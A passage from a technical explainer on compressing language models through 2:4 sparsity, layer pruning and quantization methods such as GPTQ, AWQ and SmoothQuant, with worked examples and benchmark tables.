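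Only large matrix multiplications run nearly twice as fast. Mishra and colleagues came close to this speedup on the A100 with matrices whose shared dimension was in the thousands, and they note that processing 10,000 tokens at once takes a batch of 40 texts of 256 tokens each. On the B200, a much newer NVIDIA chip, Lee and colleagues found that sparse multiplication was sometimes slower than dense multiplication at small batch sizes. Generation speed for a single user depends mainly on memory traffic, so storing each 64-bit group in 36 bits limits the speedup to 64/36, or about 1.8 times.

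Ampere's sparse instruction for 16-bit numbers also requires the 2:4 pattern, with two non-zero values in every four, so a 4:8 matrix usually has to run as a dense one. Testing 4:8 still helps researchers measure how much of the damage comes from the tightness of the pattern.

### Smaller savings at lower precision

The position codes take four bits per group at any precision, so, like a bitmap, they use up more of the saving when an engineer also quantizes the model. Huang and Liao (2026), in *Unlocking Sparse Acceleration on AMD GPUs with hipSPARSELt*, give the formula for the compressed size:

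$$\frac{\text{2:4 size}}{\text{dense size}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8b}$$

where $b$ is the number of bytes per weight. The last column below gives the greatest possible speedup when reading the weights takes all the time.

| Bits per weight | Dense group | 2:4 group | Size compared with dense | Speed limit from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 bits | 36 bits | 56% | 1.78× |
| 8 | 32 bits | 20 bits | 63% | 1.60× |
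| 4 | 16 bits | 12 bits | 75% | 1.33× |

A dense group of four 4-bit weights takes 16 bits, less than half the size of a 2:4 group at 16-bit precision, so quantization is much better than 2:4 sparsity for an engineer who mainly needs a smaller file.

Advertised size reductions often leave out the position codes. The company Neural Magic says its Sparse-Llama-3.1 models offer a twofold reduction in size, but at 16 bits the format shrinks the pruned matrices by a factor of only 1.78.

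### Chips and software that run 2:4 models

More chips now support 2:4 than in 2021. Older documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, lists NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper generations as supporting 2:4 weights with 4 or 8 bits. Lee and colleagues ran 2:4 multiplications on the newer B200 with cuSPARSELt, NVIDIA's library for them. They also list AMD's GPUs and MTIA, Meta's AI chip, as supporting the pattern.

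AMD's support begins with its MI300 series. Huang and Liao reported on the company's blog in February 2026 that 2:4 multiplications on an MI300 ran about 1.3 times as fast as dense ones at 16 bits. That figure covers single matrix multiplications, so it is weak evidence of how fast a whole chat model would run. *Initial 1250 Support*, a draft change by bethune-bryant (2026), adds both dense and sparse multiplication for another AMD chip design, gfx1250.

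Software support has been less stable. In December 2024, Red Hat (2024) announced kernels that let vLLM run 2:4 models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, on Hopper GPUs. Engineers could prepare these models with LLM Compressor, a vLLM project tool that stored them in the compressed-tensors format.

In March 2026, developers proposed removing 2:4 sparsity from both compressed-tensors and LLM Compressor. *Refactor compressors, remove sparsity & CompressedLinear* (2026), the proposed change to compressed-tensors, cites the added complexity of sparse formats as a reason. Its companion, *Remove sparse compression* (Sayers, 2026), deletes the matching code and tests from LLM Compressor on the grounds that compressed-tensors no longer supports sparse compression. A 25 March copy of the description of vLLM's *compressed-tensors* still listed 2:4. An automatically written summary of a later change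 to LLM Compressor says that sparse compression has been removed from the tool.

These changes affect the software that creates and stores 2:4 models. vLLM may still have the kernels that run them, and Lee and colleagues still used it for their own 2:4 experiments. But an engineer deploying a 2:4 model in late 2026 can't assume that the standard tools will produce a file the server can load, even though the GPU supports 2:4 sparsity. The safest course is to check the exact versions of the tools and the server, or to keep an older pair that works together.

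### Retraining a 2:4 model

In 2021, Mishra and colleagues proposed training a dense network, removing the two smallest weights in each group of four, and then repeating the whole training run with the same settings. The second run starts from the surviving weights and holds the removed ones at zero. The surviving weights can then adjust to the loss over many updates, whereas SparseGPT corrects each matrix only once.

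The 2:4 networks scored about as well as the dense ones. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scored 76.1% when dense and 76.2% as a retrained 2:4 network. BERT-large, an early language model, scored 91.9 on a question-answering test in both versions.

BERT's recovery from pruning also depended on which stage of training Mishra and colleagues repeated. Developers first train BERT on a very large collection of text and then fine-tune it on a small dataset for one task. Repeating only the fine-tuning gave the pruned model too few updates to recover, so the team repeated the training on the large collection and then fine-tuned the sparse model. For a chat model, the equivalent would be to prune the base model, repeat the most expensive stage of its training, and then do instruction tuning and safety training with the zeros in place. Someone who downloads a finished chat model can rarely do this.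 The team did find shorter schedules that worked, but the right settings differed between networks and tasks.

It is also unclear how well their results carry over to recent models. They left for future work how sparsity affects models trained to the limits of their capacity. Today's chat models are probably closer to those limits than BERT was, so they likely have fewer weights to spare.

A developer can do the retraining once and share the result. Neural Magic offers Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B, a 2:4 version of Meta's base model, as a starting point for others to fine-tune. Whoever turns it into a chat model has to supply the instruction and safety training. LLM Compressor used to support fine-tuning sparse models, but according to its documentation, its training support is deprecated from version 0.9.0 in favor of Axolotl.

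### Learning which weights to keep

Wanda and SparseGPT use a formula to choose which two weights in a group to keep. A developer can instead learn this choice, called the mask, by training, aiming for the best predictions from the whole model rather than the smallest error in one matrix. According to a post by the PyTorch project, one such method, MaskLLM, brings 2:4 models to about the accuracy of unstructured pruning.

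Learned masks can also do worse than calculated ones. Lee and colleagues tested HyperPrune, a 2026 method that trains a separate network to produce the masks. On the four tests of Qwen3-32B with 2:4 sparsity, HyperPrune averaged 24.2, while SparseGPT, which calculates its masks, averaged 60.3. HyperPrune also took 3.8 hours on one B200, nearly three times as long as SparseGPT. A second mask-learning method, ProxSparse, ran out of memory. The comparison didn't include MaskLLM, so it doesn't contradict the PyTorch post.

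PATCH, a 2025 method, also learns which parts of a matrix to leave dense. It divides the matrix into rectangular tiles and makes each one either fully dense or 2:4 sparse. Paramathic, the group behind it, reports that with PATCH, Llama-2-7B ran 1.18 to 1.38 times as fast as the dense model on an A6000 GPU, with accuracy 0.37 to 2.96% higher than MaskLLM's. However, PATCH needs a special compiler, and Lee and colleagues say it worked only on Ampere GPUs when they wrote their paper.

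### Removing less than half the weights

PATCH is one of several attempts to avoid removing a fixed 50% of the weights, which is too much for some models. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues) reports that strict 2:4 pruning cut a Qwen3 model's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%. It proposes milder patterns such as 6:8, which removes only a quarter of the weights.

Sparse tensor cores can't run 6:8 directly, so SlideSparse spreads the six remaining weights over three groups of four, two in each. The original eight weights then take up twelve places, and the software repeats some of the inputs to match. Because the tensor core skips half of the twelve, it performs six multiplications instead of eight and can be at most 8/6, or 1.33, times as fast. SlideSparse came close to this limit on compute-bound work with Qwen2.5-7B. But expanding the inputs takes time, and Lee and colleagues put SlideSparse's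 best gain for generation on a B200 at only 4%.

Their own method, SpenseGPT, avoids the expansion. It leaves one part of each MLP matrix dense, prunes the rest to 2:4 and multiplies the two parts separately with NVIDIA's existing libraries. The MLPs lose 25% of their weights if half of each matrix stays dense, and 37.5% if a quarter does. SpenseGPT doesn't prune the attention matrices.

The libraries run quickly only if the dense part is one continuous block, but the important weights may be anywhere. In the MLP, an engineer can get round this by reordering the weights. In Qwen3 and many similar models, two of the MLP's matrices widen the list of numbers and a third narrows it again. Each number in the widened list corresponds to one row in each widening matrix and one column in the narrowing one. Reordering these rows and columns in the same way across all three matrices doesn't change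 the MLP's output.

The basic version of SpenseGPT simply keeps the last part of the list dense. An improved version, SpenseGPT+, gives each number in the list a score based on Wanda's, averaged over the weights attached to it in all three matrices. It moves the highest-scoring numbers to the end, keeps their weights dense and uses SparseGPT to prune the rest. Lee and colleagues calibrated on 128 reasoning problems with worked solutions and then ran the same four tests. The average scores were:

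| Method | MLP weights removed | Qwen3-32B | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 50% | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| SpenseGPT | 37.5% | 65.4 | 70.3 |
| SpenseGPT+ | 37.5% | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| SpenseGPT | 25% | 67.2 | 71.7 |
| SpenseGPT+ | 25% | 70.8 | 73.1 |

At 25%, SpenseGPT+ kept about 99% of the dense model's average on both models. But on Qwen3-32B, the instruction-following score fell from 85.5 to 81.8 and the coding score from 60.2 to 57.7. Small gains on the other two tests offset part of these losses in the average. One of those gains, on the AIME mathematics competition, is a single extra correct answer across three runs of 30 problems, so it is probably noise.

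The position of the dense block made a surprisingly large difference. When Lee and colleagues moved the chosen numbers to the front of the list instead of the end, the average on Qwen3-32B fell from 70.8 to 29.6, and when they left the numbers where they were, it fell to 28.5. They attribute this to SparseGPT's left-to-right order, which lets a dense block at the right-hand end absorb errors from everything before it. This can't be the whole explanation, because SparseGPT with no dense block scored 60.3, about twice as high as either of the two lower scores, despite removing twice as many weights.

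At 25% sparsity, a model pruned with SpenseGPT generated text up to 1.2 times as fast as the dense model, on a B200 in FP8 with 32 simultaneous conversations. That is close to the format's limit. Even if the MLPs took all the running time, half-dense matrices could make the model at most 1.33 times as fast when arithmetic limits speed, or 1.23 times as fast when memory does. Pruning Qwen3-32B this way took under two hours on one B200 and needed no retraining.

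## Layer pruning: removing whole layers

Layer pruning, also called depth pruning, deletes entire transformer layers and leaves the others unchanged. The result is an ordinary dense model with fewer layers, so it doesn't require a sparse file format or a GPU that can skip zeros. The drawback is that deleting a layer removes its important weights along with the rest, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT can keep the most important weights in every layer.

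### Why a transformer can run with layers missing

If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is the combined correction from that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The final stream $h_L$ is the embedded token $h_0$ plus one correction from each of the $L$ layers. Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum.

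Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that the terms are not independent. If they were, losing one of 32 might hardly matter. But without layer 10, layer 11 receives $h_9$ instead of $h_{10}$, so its correction changes, and so do the corrections of all later layers. Deleting layer 10 is fairly harmless only if $h_9$ and $h_{10}$ are nearly the same. Deep layers (those near the output) should therefore be safer to remove than early ones, because fewer layers come after them.

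### What removing eight of 32 layers saves

The 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B are all the same size, so removing eight saves a quarter of the layer weights and a quarter of the layers' computation. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured the effect on an RTX A6000 GPU:

| | 32 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16.1 GB | 12.6 GB |
| KV cache per token | 128 KB | 96 KB |
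| Speed, processing a 2,048-token prompt | 1 | 1.32 |
| Speed, generating for one user | 1 | 1.30 |
| Speed, generating for 16 users | 1 | 1.31 |

Removing 8 of the 32 layers shrinks the weights by 22% rather than 25% because the embeddings stay. The eight layers take up 3.5 GB and all 32 take up 14 GB, but the model has another 2.1 GB of weights that layer pruning doesn't remove.

All three speedups are close to the limit of 32/24, or 1.33. Unlike most sparse kernels, layer pruning speeds up prompt processing as well as generation, because it cuts memory traffic and arithmetic by the same proportion. It also removes the small operations that the host processor would have to launch for the deleted layers. Chen blamed such operations for much of the lost time on the H100.

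Wee, Park and Lee (2025) note in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models* that a shortened model runs on any hardware that could run the original, because only the number of layers has changed. Removing rows and columns from the matrices also leaves a dense model, but the hardware may handle the new matrix sizes less efficiently.

The memory saving is modest, however. At 16 bits, 2:4 sparsity saves 44% on the same matrices, and an engineer would have to delete 14 of the 32 layers to match that.

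### Scores for choosing layers

ShortGPT, a method from 2024, gives each layer a Block Influence score:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \text{mean}\left(\frac{h_{\ell-1} \cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The mean is over the tokens of the calibration data, and the engineer removes the layers with the lowest scores.

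Suppose the stream held only two numbers and a layer received (3, 4). A layer that adds (0.4, −0.3) returns (3.4, 3.7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the input, so the layer scores 0.005. A layer that adds (4, −3) returns (7, 1) and scores 0.29, so pruning would remove it later. A layer that doubled the stream to (6, 8) would score 0, because the cosine ignores length. Deleting it would still have an effect, because what later layers add would be twice as large relative to the stream. A later method, Prune&Comp, adjusts for such changes with one multiplier per layer.

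Gromov and colleagues score a whole block of $n$ neighbouring layers by the angle between the stream before the block and the stream after it:

$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

This angular distance is measured at the last token of each text and averaged over many texts. For example, the angle between (3, 4) and (7, 1) is 45 degrees, which is a distance of 0.25. The engineer decides how many layers to remove, computes the average distance for every possible starting layer and deletes the block with the smallest distance.

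Both scores measure how much layers change the stream, not how much those changes affect the output. Trial removal measures the effect on the output directly. Shortened LLaMA can delete each layer on its own, record the perplexity, and then remove all the layers whose deletion raised it least. SLEB, also from 2024, removes only the layer whose deletion does the least harm, then tests all the remaining layers again. Removing eight of 32 layers with SLEB takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 trials, far fewer than the 10.5 million possible sets of eight. In Su and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, choosing 12 layers took ShortGPT about one second and a version of SLEB nearly six minutes.

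Of these methods, only SLEB retests the remaining layers after each removal, and the extra minutes this takes are usually worth it. A layer that seems dispensable in the full model may be essential once its neighbours have gone. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed nine layers from Llama-3-8B in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was about 5,900 with Shortened LLaMA, 2,550 with ShortGPT and 64 with SLEB.

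SLEB can't undo an early choice, though. In one example from Ding and colleagues, layer 27 was the least harmful single layer to remove, but the best pair was layers 10 and 11. The gain was tiny, a perplexity of 15.43 instead of 15.45. Their method tests a sample of pruned models, trains a small network to predict the results for other combinations of layers, and ranks each layer by its average contribution across many combinations. It reduced the perplexity of 64 to 45.

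### The 2024 result on deep layers

Gromov and colleagues tested their block method on seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. After deleting the layers, they briefly fine-tuned the models on web text, a step they call healing. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test with four answer choices per question.

Accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came when 45 to 55% of the layers had been removed for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a given text, followed the same pattern. The smallest angular distances were mostly between deep layers, but the last layer changed the stream greatly and had to be kept.

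A much simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last, worked almost as well after healing but did badly without it. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing mainly repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap, and doesn't teach the model new facts.

The same paper found that, even after healing, the models became steadily worse at predicting web text as they lost layers. Llama-2-70B also lost accuracy immediately on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The deep layers are therefore useful, even though the flat MMLU curve shows that the models can answer that kind of question without many of them.

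### What breaks in reasoning and long answers

Gromov and colleagues considered whether pruning hurts maths because deep layers matter for reasoning or because they matter for any answer that takes many tokens to write. When they had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning on MMLU, accuracy again stayed flat under pruning, which favours the reasoning explanation. The test was weak, because writing out the reasoning had already cut the dense model's score from about 69% to 43%.

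In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned layers from two reasoning models, which write up to thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell only gradually as it lost layers, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell sharply after it lost one layer and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

The team also varied how many tokens the models could use for thinking, from 512 to 8,192. Qwen3-8B still generally did better with more tokens after one layer was removed, but not after two or three were. s1.1-7B largely lost the benefit after a single layer was removed. It often got stuck in loops, and in one AIME problem it found the right prime number and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility.

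Small errors can also compound over a long answer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes ten steps without error 90% of the time and 200 steps only 13% of the time. A multiple-choice test may need just one step per question, so it can miss damage that ruins a long solution.

Layer pruning can cause problems besides looping. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three chat models. Removing some single layers sharply lowered scores on maths or programming, while the text remained fluent. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Others closed a square bracket with a round one, which is enough to stop a program from running. Pruning mostly preserved the quality of news summaries.

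To test arithmetic separately from writing, the team asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing certain middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy even on this test. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy across three models was 29%. Pruning had therefore damaged the models' ability to calculate as well as their ability to write a long solution.

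### Repair by fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning after pruning lets the remaining layers adjust to their new inputs. Gromov and colleagues used QLoRA to save memory. It keeps the main weights fixed in 4-bit form and trains small matrices added beside them. Each experiment fitted on one 40 GB GPU.

The training text makes a large difference. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B by Block Influence and fine-tuned it on about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, a public instruction dataset. In one run they used the answers in the dataset, and in the other they had the dense model write new answers to the same prompts. The retained scores (percentages of the dense model's scores) were:

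| Answers used for training | Seven multiple-choice tests | Four generation tests |
|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | 88% | 32% |
| Written by the dense model | 90% | 63% |

More than half of the gain in generation came from summarisation, where the retained score rose from 7% to 75%. The retained maths score rose from 47% to 76%.

In a setting that should have favoured recovery in maths, the same team trained all the remaining weights on the dense models' solutions to GSM8K training problems, then tested the models on other GSM8K problems. Llama recovered from 0.9% to 51.5% (79.3% when dense) and Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.1% to 65.2% (89.4% when dense). Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when dense.

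Training on one narrow set of problems was evidently not the best way to recover accuracy, because the broader Dolci training had worked better. With Dolci, Llama retained 76% of its original score, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, well above the 51.5% it reached with the narrow training. Mistral shows the same pattern. Shrestha and colleagues take the narrow-training results as evidence that the gap is hard to close even under good conditions, but those results don't show the most accuracy that retraining can recover.

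Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned reasoning models on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions. The larger set helped most when two or three layers were missing, but the gap between the pruned and dense models still widened as the thinking budget grew. They leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would close it.

Distillation is a more demanding repair, in which the pruned model learns to reproduce the dense model's predictions instead of only learning from a fixed text. Minitron's developers cut Llama-3.1-8B to half its layers and distilled it on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues found that the released checkpoint still did poorly at maths and simple arithmetic, even after they fine-tuned it. Its developers report better results after several more stages of training, so the loss may be recoverable, but few people who download a model can afford that training.

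### Replacing the missing layers with a linear map

ReplaceMe, a method from 2025, repairs the model without any training. It looks at the last layer before the gap, whose output is $a + m$, where $a$ is the stream after the attention block and $m$ is the MLP's correction. The engineer runs calibration text through the dense model and records $a$, $m$ and the stream $h_b$ at the far end of the layers to be removed. The method then finds the matrix $T$ that brings $a + Tm$ as close as possible to $h_b$:

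$$\min_T \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert Tm - (h_b - a) \rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly. (In practice, a small penalty on large entries of $T$ can make the solution more stable.)

The repair usually adds no weights. The MLP's last step multiplies a widened list $u$ by the narrowing matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, so $m = W_{\text{down}}u$ and $Tm = (T\,W_{\text{down}})u$. The engineer replaces $W_{\text{down}}$ with $T\,W_{\text{down}}$, which has the same size. A few architectures, such as Gemma 3, rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so $T$ has to remain a separate matrix in those models.

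A linear map can reproduce only part of what several layers of attention and MLPs do. It can't move information between tokens, for example, because it works on each token separately.

### The exact search of October 2026

All the usual ways of choosing which layers to remove are shortcuts, and until recently nobody knew how far they fell short of the best choice. Su and colleagues measured the gap by testing every option in a smaller version of the problem. They grouped layers in pairs, which leaves 16 groups in Llama-3.1-8B, and tested every set of up to six groups. They did the same for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B, and for sets of up to four groups in Qwen3-14B. Including some sets of single layers in Qwen3-1.7B, they tested about 53,000 sets, each with both plain removal and ReplaceMe's linear repair. They compared the sets on 16 short passages from WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on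 16 others.

In every model, a few groups were critical, meaning that removing just one of them more than doubled perplexity. These were usually the earliest groups, and every best set kept them.

Among the other groups, removing two that were close together did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. This extra harm shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. One possible reason is that nearby layers do similar work and can partly replace each other. The team found some support for this in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, but little in Qwen3-14B and none in Gemma.

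Without repair, it was therefore best to spread the removals out. Whenever the team removed four or more groups, the best set consisted of two or three separate runs of layers, and the best single block had a perplexity 18 to 588% higher. Repair reversed this. One linear map can absorb much of the combined effect of neighbouring layers, so the best set became a single block, or a block and one other run. The perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 13.7 when dense, show how much the choice matters:

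| Layers removed | Best set without repair | Same set after repair | ReplaceMe's block, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 40.4 | 22.2 |
| 10 of 32 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 61.9 | 28.3 |
| 12 of 32 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |

ReplaceMe picks the block whose input and output are most similar, without checking how well a linear map can replace it. Across the four models, its choice gave a perplexity 11 to 189% higher than that of the best repaired set. Even the best set of eight layers left Llama's perplexity about 60% above the dense model's, so a better search can't make this much pruning harmless, at least with paired layers and this repair.

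The team recommends repairing each candidate before scoring it. They changed SLEB's search to do this and called the result RGS. It found the best repaired set every time on the two Qwen models, and came within 0.2% of the lowest perplexity on Llama and 3.4% on Gemma. When they removed 25% or 37.5% of single layers from the four models, RGS gave 20 to 66% lower perplexity than ReplaceMe. After a short fine-tuning run on web text, RGS still had lower perplexity on that text in seven of eight cases, but by a smaller margin.

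Lower perplexity did not always mean a more capable model. With eight layers removed, the Llama model that RGS had pruned for WikiText perplexity scored 27.0% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model pruned with ShortGPT, which removed deep layers, and given the same linear repair scored 67.1%, almost as high as the dense model's 68.4%, although its perplexity was much worse than the RGS model's (39.4 against 22.6). This agrees with the 2024 finding that MMLU scores can stay high after deep layers are removed. When RGS instead chose layers by their effect on MMLU questions, the pruned model scored 67.6%.

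Selecting layers to remove by one measure can thus destroy an ability that the measure doesn't cover. Refusals are also at risk, since neither WikiText nor MMLU tests them. The study covers only English text and multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether better selection would protect long reasoning.

### Choosing layers for each prompt

The best layers to remove also depend on the task. Wee and colleagues compared two pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that differed in a single layer. Removing layer 29 instead of layer 30 cut accuracy on BoolQ from 62.2% to 38.0%, but slightly raised accuracy on two tests of common sense.

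PuDDing, a method from Wee and colleagues, chooses which layers to remove for each prompt. It first prepares a small collection of layer sets that can be removed with good results on different tasks. A small language model of about 110 million parameters then reads the prompt and predicts which set is best to remove. The device loads only the remaining layers from storage into fast memory. Wee and colleagues report accuracy more than four percentage points higher than with a fixed choice of layers, and generation more than 1.2 times as fast as with the dense model.

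PuDDing saves working memory but not storage, because the device has to keep every layer available. It also makes safety harder to test, since each set of missing layers amounts to a different model, and a harmful prompt might run on one whose refusals nobody has checked.

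## Quantization: storing weights with fewer bits

Quantization keeps every layer and every weight, but stores each weight less precisely. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The engineer therefore picks a small set of allowed values, called a grid, and rounds each weight to one of them.

### Rounding to a grid

Uniform quantization spaces the allowed values evenly. For a group of weights stored with $b$ bits each,

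$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat w = \Delta\, q$$

Here $\Delta$ is the step size (also called the scale), $q$ is the integer stored in the file, and $\hat w$ is the weight the model computes with. The software divides each weight by the step and rounds to get $q$, and later multiplies $q$ by the step to get $\hat w$. All the weights in the group share one step, so the file stores it once. This grid is symmetric around zero. Other versions also store an offset, so that the grid can run from the smallest weight to the largest.

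With 4 bits the integers run from −7 to 7. The largest weight in the eight-weight row from the pruning examples is 0.9, so the step is 0.9/7, or about 0.129:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Stored integer | 7 | −5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Restored weight | 0.900 | −0.643 | 0.643 | 0.514 | 0.129 | −0.257 | 0 | 0.257 |
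| Squared output error | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0522 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 |

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the total error is about 0.063. The sixth weight accounts for 83% of it, because its input is four times as large as the others. Unstructured pruning of half the row left an error of 0.3525 and took about 9 bits per weight. The quantized row takes 4 bits per weight plus the scale. A 16-bit scale adds 2 bits per weight in a row this short, but only 0.125 when 128 weights share it.

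Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.064 here, while pruning moved the fourth weight from 0.5 to 0. But one row doesn't establish a general rule. If the first weight were 9 instead of 0.9, the step would be ten times as large and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. The rounding error would then be 1.70, while the pruning error would still be 0.3525.

A single large weight can therefore make the grid too coarse for the other weights that share its scale. Engineers limit this problem by giving each small group of weights its own scale, which requires storing more scales.

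### GPTQ: correcting for rounding errors

GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the errors it has already made. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, use the same mathematics that SparseGPT later applied to pruning. After rounding weight $w_m$ to $\hat w_m$, the method changes the remaining weights in the row by

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m - \hat w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}$$

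where $H$ again measures how strongly the inputs vary together. With $\hat w_m = 0$, this is SparseGPT's formula for removing a weight.

Suppose, as before, that inputs 4 and 6 have a correlation of 0.8. Plain rounding then gives the row an error of 0.057, slightly less than with uncorrelated inputs because two of the errors partly cancel. If GPTQ first rounds the sixth weight from −0.2 to −0.257, it compensates by raising the fourth weight from 0.5 to 0.683, which rounds to 0.643. That value is worse for the fourth weight alone, but it reduces the row's error to 0.031.

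Rounding the fourth weight first would not have helped, because its error is so small that the sixth weight would move only from −0.2 to −0.203, which still rounds to −0.257. Like SparseGPT, GPTQ normally works through the columns in a fixed order, and Frantar and colleagues found that the order generally makes little difference in large layers. However, *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that GPTQ needs a reordering trick for some models, such as LLaMA-7B and OPT-66B.

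Like Wanda and SparseGPT, GPTQ calibrates on 128 passages from C4. It quantizes one transformer layer at a time, then runs the passages through the quantized layer so that the next layer's corrections account for the inputs it will receive. Quantizing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on one A100 GPU. At 4 bits, the model's perplexity rose from 8.34 to 8.37 with GPTQ and to 10.54 with plain rounding. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68, or 8.45 when each group of 128 weights had its own scale.

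### AWQ: protecting weights with large inputs

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) leaves the rounding rule alone and changes the numbers before rounding. It multiplies the weights on an important input by a factor $s$ and divides the input by $s$:

$$w\,x = (s\,w)\cdot\frac{x}{s}$$

Before rounding, the output is the same. Afterwards, the rounding error is about as large as before, but it multiplies a smaller input.

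In the example row, setting $s = 2$ for the sixth input changes the weight to −0.4 and the stored integer to −3, and reduces the input's norm from 4 to 2. This weight's contribution to the squared error drops from 0.052 to 0.0008, and the row's total drops from 0.063 to 0.011. Part of that is luck, since −0.4 is close to a grid point. On average, doubling a weight this way cuts its squared error to a quarter.

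Too large a factor does harm. With $s = 8$, the sixth weight becomes −1.6, the largest in magnitude in the row, so the step grows to 0.229 for every weight and the total error is 0.027. In a real matrix, the factor also scales that input's weights in every other row, where they may already be large.

AWQ therefore searches for a compromise. It sets each factor to

$$s_j = (\text{average size of input } j)^{\alpha}$$

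and tries values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on a small calibration sample, keeping the one that changes the layer's output least. Software can usually build the division by $s_j$ into the preceding operation, so it costs nothing when the model runs.

Lin, Tang and colleagues developed AWQ after testing which weights matter. Quantizing OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight columns with the largest inputs at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37. AWQ also reached 11.39, without the awkward mixture of 3-bit and 16-bit weights. Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning also comes from taking input size into account.

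AWQ and GPTQ both depend on calibration text. AWQ mainly needs the average size of each input, while GPTQ fits its corrections to the relationships between inputs. Lin, Tang and colleagues argue that this can make GPTQ overfit the calibration text and do worse on other kinds of text.

### SmoothQuant: making activations fit in 8 bits

GPTQ and AWQ quantize only the weights and leave the activations at 16 bits. Quantizing the activations too is harder because a few of them are very large, which is also why magnitude pruning works badly. These outliers set the step size, so ordinary activations are rounded to only two or three values.

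In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that OPT-66B averaged 69.5% on four tests at 16 bits and 33.1% with 8-bit activations that all shared one step. The outliers stay in the same few positions for every token, so using a separate step for each position restored the average to 69.4%. But fast matrix hardware can't use such steps, because each output is a sum over all the inputs and the chip would have to rescale every product before adding it. It can apply a scale efficiently only once the sum is complete.

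SmoothQuant moves part of the difficulty into the weights, which are easier to quantize. It divides input $j$ by

$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

and multiplies the weights on that input by the same number. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the input and its weights end up with the same maximum.

Suppose most inputs and all the weights have magnitudes up to 1, but one outlier input reaches 64. An 8-bit grid has 127 steps on each side of zero, so an input of 1 is only about two steps from zero. SmoothQuant divides the outlier by 8 and multiplies the corresponding weights by 8. The largest input and largest weight are now both 8, so an input or weight of 1 is about 16 steps from zero.

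SmoothQuant uses the same identity as AWQ, but AWQ enlarges weights to protect them from rounding, while SmoothQuant enlarges them so that it can shrink the activations. Xiao and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for most models and 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more outliers.

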